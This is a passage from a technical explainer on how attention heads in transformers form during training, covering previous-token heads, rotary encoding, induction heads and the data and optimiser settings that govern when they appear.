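If the values must differ in usefulness before attention can focus, the output side of a head should learn first. Bietti and colleagues found this in 2023. They generated sequences from the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's works, except that certain trigger characters were always followed by a particular character, chosen afresh for each sequence. To predict that character, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the trigger.

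Researchers simplified a two-layer transformer until only three matrices needed training to learn the attention pattern: one for the attention scores in each layer, and the output matrix of the second head. They then froze some of these matrices for the first 300 steps. Training the score matrices achieved nothing while the output matrix was frozen at its random values. But when the score matrices were frozen instead, the output matrix still learned the right associations between the tokens it received and the tokens it should predict, even though attention was almost uniform.

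A head can learn what to do with a token before it can find that token. Uniform attention mixes everything in the sequence, so the predictions are poor. But after a trigger has appeared once, the mixture always contains the correct character, while other characters are no more common than usual. Over many sequences, this small excess is enough for the output matrix to learn the correct response. The positions that hold the right character then have a lower b than the rest, and gradient descent can use this difference to adjust the attention scores. The result was an induction head. Muşat and colleagues later reduced this process to three parameters.

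Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive a similar order for natural text. Their model has several attention layers, a causal mask, relative position encoding and a residual stream, and it trains all its matrices at once. When every matrix starts at zero, the order follows from the chain rule:

1. The first step changes only the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions. It begins to store which token tends to follow which.
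2. The second step also changes the value matrices, because errors can now pass back through the prediction matrix. They begin to store which tokens tend to appear earlier in the context of others.
3. The third step also changes the query-key and position parameters, because the values now differ in usefulness. The query-key matrix begins to store how well one token predicts what follows another.

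The leading terms differ greatly in size. After three steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the theoretical coefficient on the relevant corpus statistics is 0.015 for the prediction matrix, 0.000075 for the value matrix, and about a billionth for the query-key matrix. Small random starting weights lead to the same leading terms.

Im and colleagues tested the theory by training a three-layer model on TinyStories and measuring the cosine similarity between its matrices and the predicted ones, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. At the lower rate, the predictions stayed accurate well beyond the first five or so steps that the formal guarantee covers.

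They then removed the predicted part of each matrix from the model with the higher rate. This raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29 for the prediction matrix, to between 6.19 and 6.53 for a value matrix, and by at most 0.012 for a query-key matrix. The query-key matrices had moved in the predicted direction but contributed almost nothing to the model's predictions. This fits the proposed order well, but it also means the theory describes how attention begins and explains much less about heads that already do useful work.

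The comparison with Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints, is rougher because that model has feed-forward layers and many heads per layer. Early in training, the token associations in its query-key matrices agreed strongly with the theory in every layer except the first, but by step 512 they had begun to diverge from the theory. Im and colleagues looked at individual heads in three layers, and the heads in the middle layer diverged from one another soonest.

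The values start learning before the attention scores, but attention may still finish first. The score gradients vanish when the positions a head attends to have become equally useful, but the values continue to change as long as the predictions contain errors. Agarwal and colleagues report that in related experiments attention patterns looked stable while the values kept improving.

### How learning speed affects the final pattern

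The speed at which each part learns can also change where training ends. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, study a one-layer model that must identify a sequence's class and so predict the next token. Some tokens appear in only one class, as "cat" might, and others, like "on", appear in all of them. Let α be the total weight on the informative tokens and p the probability of the right answer. Under strong symmetry assumptions, the query-key and output-value products each grow along a fixed direction, so a single number gives the size of each:

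growth of query-key size ∝ η_QK × (output-value size) × α(1 − α) × (1 − p)

growth of output-value size ∝ η_OV × α × (1 − p)

Here η_QK and η_OV are the two learning rates. The output-value size starts at zero, so the query-key product cannot grow at first. The factor α(1 − α), from the worked example, stalls learning when attention saturates. The factor 1 − p stops both products from growing once the model predicts correctly, even if attention is still spread out.

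The final pattern depends on which product contributes more to reducing the errors. In simulations with a ratio η_QK/η_OV of 100, nearly all the attention weight ended up on the informative tokens. With a ratio of 0.01, attention stayed close to uniform. The loss approached zero in both cases.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy also trained models on three real datasets whose annotations mark the relevant words. They raised the learning rate only for W_Q and W_K. The last column shows how often a large share of the attention fell on the marked words.

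| Task | Increase in query-key rate | Test score | Cases with attention concentrated on relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 20 times | 56.1 → 56.9 | 12.7% → 43.0% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 100 times | 92.4 → 93.4 | 41.7% → 76.9% |
| Hate speech detection (HateXplain) | 30 times | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0% → 43.5% |

Attention changed a great deal, with little effect on performance. The data still determined which words were worth attending to, but an optimiser setting largely determined how strongly the heads attended to them. The training task alone therefore cannot explain how sharp a pattern is. Learning rate increases of 20 to 100 times are far from normal practice, where one rate usually covers all the matrices, so ordinary differences between training runs are probably smaller.

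The growth equations allow for both these results and those of Agarwal and colleagues, who got faster learning by speeding up the values. Early on, the output-value size is close to zero and holds attention back, so faster values help. Later, fast values can remove the errors before attention has time to focus. The run by Agarwal and colleagues never got far beyond chance, which places it in the early period.

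### What the simplified models leave out

The formulas for the gradients hold for a head at any depth in a standard transformer, with small changes for rescaled vectors or rotary encoding. Accounts of what happens over thousands of steps are much less certain. Agarwal and colleagues analyse one head with no residual stream, and Chen and Luo's proofs cover only tasks with two possible answers. Bietti and colleagues freeze the token vectors, which normally change throughout training. Dong and colleagues froze random query and key matrices instead, and showed that heads can acquire patterns through changes in the token vectors alone.

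Several of these models also merge W_Q and W_K into one matrix. This is convenient, but it removes the mutual dependence that makes attention start slowly. The merged matrix in the model of Im and colleagues can become nonzero at the third step, whereas two separate matrices that both started at zero would stay at zero. The order in which the matrices are learned may carry over to ordinary models, but the exact timing does not.

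Another gap is that most of the theory assumes plain gradient descent, in which a tiny gradient means a tiny step. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it can move W_Q and W_K at a reasonable speed even when their gradients are small, and this could remove the slow start. Chen and Luo used a variant of Adam in their artificial task and still saw W_Q and W_K lag behind the other matrices. This is some evidence that the slow start also occurs with Adam, though their model was very small.

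Depth adds a difficulty that a one-layer analysis cannot capture, because an early head's output may be useful only when a later head uses it. Until the later head begins to form, gᵢ contains little information about where the early head should attend. In the two-layer model of Bietti and colleagues, training the second layer's score matrix before the first layer's was easier than training them in the reverse order.

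## Heads that attend to the previous token

A previous-token head's attention pattern can be drawn as a grid, with a row for each current position and a column for each position it can attend to. Most of the weight falls in a stripe just below the main diagonal. Researchers find these heads by averaging the weight on that stripe over many texts. They often use random tokens so that the meaning of the words cannot explain the result.

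This test is loose. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads give more average weight to the previous token than to the token at any other fixed distance. Their focus on the previous token ranges from diffuse to very sharp. By one measure, the previous token outweighs the alternatives by about two to one in head 3.3 and by about a hundred to one in head 4.11.

A stricter cutoff helps only somewhat. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) divides the weight on the previous token by the weight it would get under uniform attention, and requires a ratio of at least 100. Three language models with about a billion active parameters (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE) each have eight or nine heads that pass, mostly in early layers. In a text of 256 tokens, the uniform weight is about 0.004, so a head can pass with a weight of 0.39 on the previous token and most of its attention elsewhere. However, Xu reports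 some ratios above a million, which this formula cannot produce. The calculation probably divides by the weight the head gives to other positions instead, in which case a weight of only 0.28 would be enough to pass.

The *head_detector* module in TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, has options to ignore attention to the start token and to the current token. With both switched on, a head that splits its attention between the start token and the previous one can look much more like a pure previous-token head than it is.

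### Learned position vectors

GPT-2 small has a learned position vector for each of its 1,024 positions. A previous-token head could therefore work by lookup, with a query-key product that is high whenever the vector for position i is paired with the vector for position i − 1. One matrix has to do this for all 1,023 pairs, which is easiest if the vectors are arranged regularly. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* reports that they form a helix when plotted. Moving back one position is nearly the same rotation everywhere on the helix, so the matrix can store one rotation instead of 1,023 separate pairs.

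*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports that Farrell found another helix in a small model with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. The vector for the last position lies off the helix, near the centre. No later position can attend to it, and if training scored only predictions of tokens within the text, that vector never affected the loss. This suggests that the helix was learned in training, since the one vector that had no effect on the loss is not on it. Not every model has a helix. Among Meta's OPT models, the position vectors of the 350-million-parameter version show a periodic structure like GPT-2's, but those of the larger versions do not.

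Farrell's model comes close to a pure lookup. In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell ran it on position vectors alone. From position 8, head 0.3 scored position 7 highest, followed by positions 6 and 8, which scored roughly the same. After softmax, practically all the weight was on position 7. With random tokens added, the head split most of its weight between the previous token and the start token, and gave positions 6 and 8 about 0.07 each.

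Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small attends to the previous token by a less direct method. Averaging the model's position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one vector, hardly changes the model's output or the head's attention pattern. The head must be getting precise positions from another source.

A slowly turning helix separates neighbouring positions poorly. Suppose it turns by 0.1 radians per position, and the score is 10 times the cosine of the angle between a position and the target. The target scores 10 and its neighbours score 9.95, so each neighbour gets 95% as much weight as the target.

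The early previous-token heads, such as 2.2 and 3.3, avoid this problem. Near the current position, their scores rise with position. The causal mask removes everything after the current token. The heads also give low scores to tokens that match the current one, including the current token itself, so the previous token gets the highest score.

For example, suppose the attention score rises by 1 with each position and the current token's score is then lowered by 3. In a long text, the previous token gets about 58% of the weight, the one before it 21%, and the current token 8%. This is a blurred previous-token head, and it depends on both the mask, which is imposed, and the scores, which are fitted.

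A head that avoids copies of the current token also avoids the previous token when the two are the same. Even head 4.11 has trouble with such repeats. It gives a high score directly to the previous position, but it appears to find that position by combining signals that earlier heads left in the residual stream. Stopping every fifth position from attending to the previous one in layers 0 to 3 disrupts 4.11's pattern, although the position vectors remain intact. Blurring the position information in the residual stream just before layer 2 badly damages head 2.2, but doing so just before layer 4 has little effect on 4.11.

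### Rotary encoding

Instead of adding position vectors, rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to its position in the text. In the usual setting, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. Because queries and keys both turn, only the distance d between them affects the dot product. If the two arrows have lengths |q| and |k|, turn at rate ω and start at an angle φ to each other, they contribute

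|q| |k| cos(ωd + φ)

to the dot product, and the head adds up the contributions of all its pairs.

Training can set φ so that the peak falls at d = 1. A single pair with ω = 1 and φ = −1 that contributes 10 cos(d − 1) to the score separates the previous token from its immediate neighbours very well. But the arrow completes a full turn in a little over six tokens, so the token seven back gets about two thirds as much weight as the previous token. Splitting the score between this pair and one that turns half as fast, 5 cos(d − 1) + 5 cos((d − 1)/2), gives the last two columns.

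| Tokens back | Score, one pair | Weight relative to previous token | Score, two pairs | Weight relative to previous token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 1 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 0.67 | −0.1 | 0.00004 |
| 14 | 9.1 | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.56 |

The slower pair removes the false peak at seven, but it worsens the one at fourteen and makes the immediate neighbours harder to tell apart. Cancelling the remaining peaks requires more rates. Fast pairs distinguish positions well but are unreliable over long distances, as *WavePrune* (2026) also notes.

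*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any fixed length of text, a head with rotary encoding can put arbitrarily close to all of its weight on the previous token. The construction gives every position the same query and the same key, with the key offset by one step of rotation. Making these vectors longer concentrates more weight on the previous token. One pair is enough in principle, because an arrow that turns by 1 radian per token never returns exactly to its starting angle. But it comes very close after 44 tokens, so the 10 in the example would have to be about 29,000 for the token 45 back to get only 1% of the previous token's weight.

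They also prove that a head without any position encoding cannot do this. Consider a start token followed by the same token twice. The second and third positions have identical keys, so the third position must give them equal weight, and neither can get more than half. The proof covers only a head in isolation, as in a model's first layer. Heads in later layers can use position information that earlier heads have recovered from the causal mask, which is roughly how GPT-2 small sharpens its pattern.

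Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs each, has a previous-token head in its first layer. Most of the model's heads rely on the slow pairs, but this one relies heavily on the fastest. Barbero and colleagues measured its scores on a short text. The previous token scored between 13.7 and 35.3, and the current token never scored above 5.2. The smallest gap between the two was 10.6, which gives the previous token about 40,000 times the weight of the current one.

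The researchers call the head's method strikingly similar to their construction, which is a little generous. The head's scores reached only 18% to 45% of their upper limit, the product of the query and key lengths (divided by √d), which a score reaches when query and key line up perfectly after rotation. Heads that attend to the current token reached 70% or more. Still, the head can focus on the previous token because softmax requires only a large gap between scores, which the head has.

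The construction also assumes nearly constant queries and keys, which is realistic. *TriAttention* (2026) reports that in about 90% of the heads of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba language model, these vectors cluster tightly around a fixed direction before rotation. A sum of cosines based only on the average query and key predicted the real scores fairly well, with an average correlation above 0.5 in each of three models. A preference for certain distances is therefore common, and previous-token heads are an extreme case.

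Models may nevertheless not need the fastest-rotating pairs. Barbero and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on Wikipedia. Removing all position encoding raised perplexity from 4.46 to 4.86, but removing the rotation from the fastest quarter of the pairs left it at 4.46. The fastest remaining pair turns by about 0.1 radians per token, too little to distinguish neighbouring tokens easily. Either the model found another way to attend to the previous token, or it did almost as well with a less sharp pattern.

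### Position or content

The examples so far mix two kinds of attention. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas et al., 2025) gives a way to separate them by shuffling the earlier tokens while keeping the current one fixed. The head is acting positionally if its scores stay with the positions, but if they move with the tokens, it is acting on content, which the paper calls symbolic.

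A head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives every earlier token the same score. If two tokens swap places, a positional head keeps the same score at each position, while a symbolic head moves each score with its token. A head that does both must therefore give the two tokens equal scores. Urrutia and colleagues extend this to heads that are only approximately positional or symbolic, showing that the closer a head comes to being both, the less its scores can vary.

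By this standard, the early previous-token heads in GPT-2 small are not purely positional, because they avoid copies of the current token. A first-layer head without position encoding is always symbolic. Gemma 7B has a head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. It gives the apostrophe a score of about 7, the start token about 2, and most other tokens negative scores. Its average attention pattern over ordinary text would hardly identify it as a previous-token head, though it depends on the previous position whenever it attends to an apostrophe.

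Urrutia and colleagues applied their measure to models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families. They swapped blocks of text in prompts that listed 256 people and their favourite colours. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally, matching the findings on Gemma 7B. But the fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, which implies nearly uniform attention.

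This seems to conflict with the idea that previous-token heads rely on the fastest pairs. The measure averages attention over each block, which may explain part of the apparent conflict. The fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens, so its peaks and troughs could cancel within a block. A head that combines many pairs can also have a sharp peak that none of them has alone.

### Why the loss rewards the pattern

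Without attention, a model can predict the next token only from the current token and its position, which often isn't enough. Suppose two continuations of a token are equally likely, and the token before it determines which one is right. A model that uses only the current token has an average loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, on this prediction, but using the previous token as well can bring the loss close to zero.

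The need for information from the previous token is especially clear when a word is split into several tokens, because the last piece alone may not identify the word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined twelve language models and found that a few early heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the word's last piece, and a feed-forward layer then combines the two. This reassembly happens mostly in the first 6–30% of layers, and its depth depends on the type of position encoding, not the model's size.

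Many predictions depend on information about the previous token, and training on them produces a positional pattern. The tokens differ between examples but the distance is always one, so updates that favour a distance of one add up, while updates that depend on particular tokens partly cancel.

Later heads also benefit from a record of what came before each token, and induction heads normally depend on one. Rotary encoding makes this record more important because it rotates queries and keys but not values, so a head cannot simply pass on position vectors. An exercise from Transformer Circuits, a research site on how transformers work, describes an alternative in which an early head copies the preceding token's content and a later head uses the copy in its queries and keys.

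An experiment on GPT-2 small shows that this record can affect a prediction. The prompt called for repeating the word "turtle", which the model predicted with 99% probability. Redirecting the attention of head 4.11 and doubling its output made "pirate" the top prediction, at 65%. Redirecting the attention without doubling the output had little effect, probably because other previous-token heads supplied much of the same information. A weak effect from altering one such head is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the pattern.

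### Heads that look further back

Head 0.0 in Farrell's model spreads its weight over the last four or five tokens, with a peak two back. Based on position vectors alone, it gives 0.59 to the token two back, 0.28 to the previous token and about 0.10 to the token three back. It does a similar job to a previous-token head, though it isn't one under any strict definition.

In *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, Farrell tested whether the next layer uses this blurred record. The text contained two sequences that differed only in their first and last tokens, such as A X B and C X D, and later repeated A X. To prefer B over D, the model must use the token before X. It gave B a probability of 0.065 and D 0.013. The preference shrank as the shared middle grew, to 0.052 against 0.044 for sequences of five tokens, and disappeared at six, which matches how far back head 0.0 attends. Replacing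 the activations of individual heads supported this, since in longer sequences the previous-token head mattered less and head 0.0 became the most important head in its layer.

A single head may not be the right unit for studying previous-token attention. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simpler components, many of which span several heads. The model's clearest previous-token head, 1.1, gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Removing one query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of the layer that had strongly attended to them, while removing other query components had no distinguishable effect. The first component also helps heads attend to earlier punctuation when it interacts with a different key component.

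Training had therefore produced one mechanism for attending to the previous token, shared between heads and strongest in head 1.1. The heads do not seem to be simple duplicates, because their value matrices appear to read largely different information from the tokens they attend to. Calling 1.1 "the previous-token head" would leave out the other heads' part in the mechanism and 40% of what 1.1 attends to.

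### The start-token failure

Farrell's model can usually copy a pair of tokens it has seen once. If A and B appear at positions 1 and 2, after the start token, and A appears again later, the model predicts B next with an average probability of 0.055. If there is no start token and the pair begins at position 0, the probability falls to about 7 in a million, which is lower than the 20 in a million from a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens.

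The previous-token head may be part of the cause. When its attention is computed from position vectors alone, it attends from every position to the one before, except from position 1 to position 0. This cannot fully explain the problem, because the attention pattern looks normal again when token vectors are added. Farrell suggests that the problem may instead be in what the head copies from position 0, or in how the induction head uses the copy.

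The failure probably comes from the format of the training data. If every training text began with the same start token, no ordinary token ever appeared at position 0, so copying one from there never lowered the loss. The architecture doesn't prevent such copying. Learned position vectors make it easy for a model to learn to treat position 0 as an exception, because that position has its own vector, whereas rotary encoding treats a step from position 1 to position 0 like any other step of one.

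An ordinary test could easily miss this because TransformerLens adds a start token by default, even for models trained without one. The text being studied therefore normally begins at position 1.

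## Heads that match repeated tokens, and the training data that produces them

A previous-token head can rely on position alone, but a matching head has to compare tokens.

The duplicate-token head is the simpler kind. Its query and key each carry the identity of the token at their position, and their product gives a high score when the two identities match. One layer is enough for this, as head 0.1 in GPT-2 small shows. But the current token always matches itself, and if it gets the same score as an earlier copy, neither can have more than half the attention weight. A head that attends mainly to the earlier copy therefore needs another signal, such as position, to lower the current token's score.

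An induction head attends to the token just after an earlier copy of the current token. Suppose a text contains A B … A. From the second A, the head should attend to B because A came before it, but B's token vector contains no information about A. A head computes each attention score only from the residual streams at two positions, so a head in an earlier layer must first copy that information to B's position. Accordingly, Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in single-layer models.

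### The circuit step by step

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the computation into five steps. For the text A B … A, they are:

1. At B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to A.
2. That head adds A's identity to the residual stream at B, which now holds both B's own identity and a record that A came before.
3. The later head reads the right part of the residual stream for each purpose. Its query comes from the current token's identity, its keys from the records, and its values from the identity of the token at each position.
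4. The query from the second A matches the key at B, so B gets a high score.
5. The value-output product raises the probability that B comes next.

The two heads depend heavily on each other. Suppose the later head can see 100 tokens, a full match scores 6 and every other position scores 0. B then gets about 80% of the later head's weight. If the earlier head puts only 60% of its own weight on A, the record at B is weaker and the score might fall to 3.6, which leaves B with about 27%.

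None of the steps depends on what A and B are, so an induction head works even on pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. A stored table of common word pairs could not do this. The tokens also don't have to match exactly. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that also helps with translation. It attends from a word in one language to the word that should come next in an earlier version of the sentence in another language.

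### The prefix-matching score

Researchers find induction heads by giving the model a sequence of s random tokens twice in a row. The prefix-matching score is the average weight that tokens in the second copy give to the token after their earlier copy:

prefix-matching score = (1/s) Σᵢ weight(i, i − s + 1), for i from s + 1 to 2s

With s = 4, the fifth token is a copy of the first, so the formula uses the fifth token's attention weight on the second. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that attends only to exact copies of the current token scores 0 because all its weight falls one place too early. With 50 random tokens, a common choice, uniform attention scores about 0.014.

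The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to, which they measure with a separate copying score. Their translation head scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, while a head that mainly repeats text scored 0.75 and 0.89. They suspect that later layers process the translation head's output further.

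### The abrupt onset

The claim that induction heads appear suddenly comes from Olsson and colleagues. In their language models, prefix-matching scores rose sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which is 1–2% of the way through training a large model. The loss curve had a visible bump in the same window.

The models also became better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 before the window and about 0.4 after it, in models of very different sizes. They call this improvement in-context learning.

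Individual predictions changed as copying would change them. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To test whether one-layer models fail because they lack a record of each position's preceding token, the researchers gave each head a trainable number that sets how much each key is mixed with the key from the position before. This lets a single layer match against the preceding token. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. These results are good evidence that the missing record is the main obstacle, at least in small models.

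No scheduled change in the learning rate occurred during the window, so the onset was not simply a response to one. But apart from a few runs on another dataset, all the models saw the same tokens in the same order. The similar timing of induction head formation across these models is therefore weak evidence about other training runs.

### A minimal model of the onset

Muşat and colleagues studied a task that requires an induction head and little else. Each text lists item-label pairs, then repeats one item, and the model must give its label. They first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers. The head in the first layer learned to attend to the previous position, and the head in the second layer learned to match the repeated item against the first head's output.

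They then simplified the model until they could analyse its training. They merged the query and key matrices, removed the value matrices, and appended each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so that different kinds of information never overlap. This model has 28D² parameters, where D is the length of an item's vector, or 114,688 when D = 64.

Muşat and colleagues prove that training can change this model in only 19 independent ways, however large D is. The proof makes three assumptions:

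- All weights start at zero.
- Each step uses the average gradient over all possible texts, not over a sample.
- The data favour no direction. Rotating all the item and label vectors together, or all the position vectors, gives data that are equally likely.

The third assumption matters most, because if no direction is special, the average gradient cannot point towards any one in particular, and each block of a weight matrix can only grow as a whole. The position vectors allow one exception, because a fixed transformation links each item's position vector to its label's, and training can strengthen that link.

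In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. The first, α, makes each label attend to the item before it. The second, β, makes the repeated item attend to the label whose record matches it. The third, γ, makes the model output the label it attends to. When the researchers trained only these three, the loss fell in almost the same way but slightly sooner. The finding that three numbers are enough comes from these experiments and is not part of the proof.

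A second proof, about timing, assumes that only α, β and γ can change, that they start at zero and change continuously, that all the vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. Under these assumptions, γ always emerges first, then β, then α. With N pairs in the text, γ emerges after a time proportional to N, and the whole induction head is present after a time proportional to N².

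The order follows from how much signal each number has to learn from:

- **γ:** As in the experiment of Bietti and colleagues, the model can learn what to output while attention is still uniform. The correct label's share of the average it receives is proportional to 1/N, which is enough for γ to start growing.
- **β:** The second head now benefits from finding the right label, but the records it needs are faint because the first head still attends uniformly. This reduces the gradient to the order of 1/N².
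- **α:** Once β and γ are in place, sharper records improve the prediction immediately, so α grows quickly.

In this model, the causal mask is imposed by design, but it provides the signal that training uses to fit β and produce a learned attention pattern. Under uniform attention, the first item leaves a stronger record at its own label, where it is one of two visible tokens, than at the next label, where it is one of four.

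The heads may form in a different order in language models. In this task, previous-token attention is useful only for supporting the induction head, but in ordinary text it also helps the model recognise words that span several tokens, so it could form first.

### Why the change is sudden

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* groups the five steps into three subcircuits and attributes the sudden change to their interaction. Each subcircuit is of little use until the others work, so steady growth in each can produce a rapid change in the full circuit, as with the query and key matrices of a single head. For example, if the benefit is the product of the three subcircuits' strengths, it is 0.1% of its final value when each strength is at 10% and 73% when each is at 90%.

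Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give a different explanation, which covers only the previous-token step. Their model has one attention layer and must output the preceding token at each position. They use Bayesian statistics to work out which attention pattern is most probable after training on a given number of texts. A pattern is more probable the better it fits the data and the smaller the weights it requires.

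With few training texts, uniform attention is the most probable pattern because it needs no large weights. Each extra text makes attending to the previous token more probable relative to uniform attention. Under softmax, these two patterns are separate optima with less probable patterns in between. In experiments by Lavie and colleagues, the most probable pattern therefore jumped from uniform to previous-token attention at around 300 texts. Models trained with Adam changed at about the same point. When the researchers replaced softmax with attention that uses the scores directly as weights, the previous-token pattern appeared gradually.

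The jump in this model is therefore sudden because of softmax, which is part of the architecture, while the pattern itself comes from the data. Lavie and colleagues also conclude that such a jump comes without warning, but this is too strong to apply to language models. Their jump appears between training runs on different amounts of data, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw a change over time within one run. The theory also leaves out the matching head, the causal mask and next-token prediction.

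A third possible explanation, that the change only looks sudden because of how researchers measure it, cannot account for the whole effect. Aoyama and colleagues note that accuracy on repeated sequences counts a prediction as correct only if the right token ranks first, so accuracy does not change if that token rises from last place to second among 50,257. But the right token's average rank and the prefix-matching score also changed abruptly, at about the same time.

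### Predicting the onset in language models

Aoyama and colleagues tested what determines the date of the onset by varying the batch size B (the number of texts per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per text). They fitted a formula to 35 models in which induction heads formed:

updates before onset ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The numerator is about 574,000. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula puts the onset at about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The Pythia models, which use 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per update, should reach the onset after about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens.

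When each update contains more tokens, the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens in total. Doubling the context size reduces the number of updates needed by about 35% and increases the number of tokens by about 30%. Doubling the batch size reduces updates by about 23% and increases tokens by about 55%.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, which slightly overstates how good the formula is. The number of tokens equals the number of updates multiplied by B and C, and the tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so much of the agreement would follow from that range alone. In a stricter test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of updates for models left out of the fit, which is still impressive for a formula that uses only two settings known before training starts. The exponents are approximate. When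 Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to six settings with three seeds each, the exponents averaged 0.47 for batch size and 0.59 for context size.

Model size had no detectable effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained models only up to 350 million parameters themselves, and the larger ones are all Pythia models. These support the claim that size matters little, but because they all have the same batch and context sizes, they can't be used to test whether the exponents also hold for large models.

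### Does a longer context help?

These results seem to conflict. In Muşat and colleagues' model, longer texts delay the induction head, but Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that longer texts make it form after fewer training updates.

Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study, in which longer contexts slowed learning on a recall task. They suggest that a longer context supplies more tokens per update and contains more repeated pairs, but also makes the right token harder to find. They think the first two effects usually outweigh the third in language modelling.

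The same explanation fits the results of Muşat and colleagues, although this is an inference that neither study tested. In their task, each text, however long, has one repeated item and one prediction that counts towards the loss, so extra pairs only add distractors. In language modelling, every position counts towards the loss, and longer texts contain more repeats to learn from.

The two studies also measure time differently. Muşat and colleagues assume that each training step uses the average over all possible texts, so their result can't be converted into a number of tokens. The quadratic growth also depends on tiny gradients producing tiny steps, which an optimiser such as Adam partly prevents.

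Some evidence suggests that the third effect exists in language models too. Using a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the onset comes later again at the longest contexts. They are unsure whether this is systematic or whether harder retrieval causes it. A cleaner experiment would add unrelated tokens while keeping the number of repeats and scored predictions fixed.

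### How much repetition is enough

Models trained with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens never formed induction heads, probably because more than 95% of texts that short contain no repeated pair of tokens. To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context sizes fixed and changed the share of training texts with a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but did not clearly change when it began to rise. When only 30% of the texts had a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

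They then separated two properties of repetition. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the text. *Reliability* is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four begin a pair that occurred earlier (A B and E F), so the reliability is 0.5.

Across 60 models trained on artificial text, frequency and reliability both affected whether induction heads formed, but reliability mattered more than twice as much. The heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, although both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs. This is expected if the heads form because they improve predictions, since at a reliability of 0.1 the token an induction head promotes is wrong nine times out of ten.

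The following values are the reliabilities at which the best head's prefix-matching score should reach one half, according to the boundary that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to these results.

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |

These thresholds do not carry over to natural text. In CC100, the web corpus the researchers used for their other experiments, texts of 1,024 tokens have an average frequency of 0.46 and an average reliability of 0.14. That reliability is too low by the fitted boundary, yet models trained on CC100 do form induction heads. One possible reason is that every token in the artificial text had the same repetition rates. In natural text, a name may reliably be followed by the same token as before, while "the" rarely is, so the low average includes many cases where copying works well.

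Repetition also depends on choices designers make before training. A smaller vocabulary splits more words into several tokens, which creates more repeated pairs. For the same CC100 texts, reliability at 1,024 tokens is 0.12 with Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 0.17 with T5's vocabulary of about 32,000. The corpus matters more. With GPT-2's vocabulary, reliability is 0.14 in CC100 and 0.54 in the Pile, a more varied collection used to train the Pythia models.

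Properties other than repetition also mattered. In a third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from nine artificial distributions. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only when a few tokens were very common, as in natural language, and the tokens fell into categories with similar continuations. When the underlying distribution made each token independent of the one before, even very high repetition did not produce a high prefix-matching score. Some of these models still repeated sequences fairly well, and the researchers could not explain how.

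Duplicate-token heads may depend less on how reliably the same token follows each repeat, because the earlier copy exists whether or not the next token matches. Aoyama and colleagues did not measure these heads.

### When a positional shortcut wins

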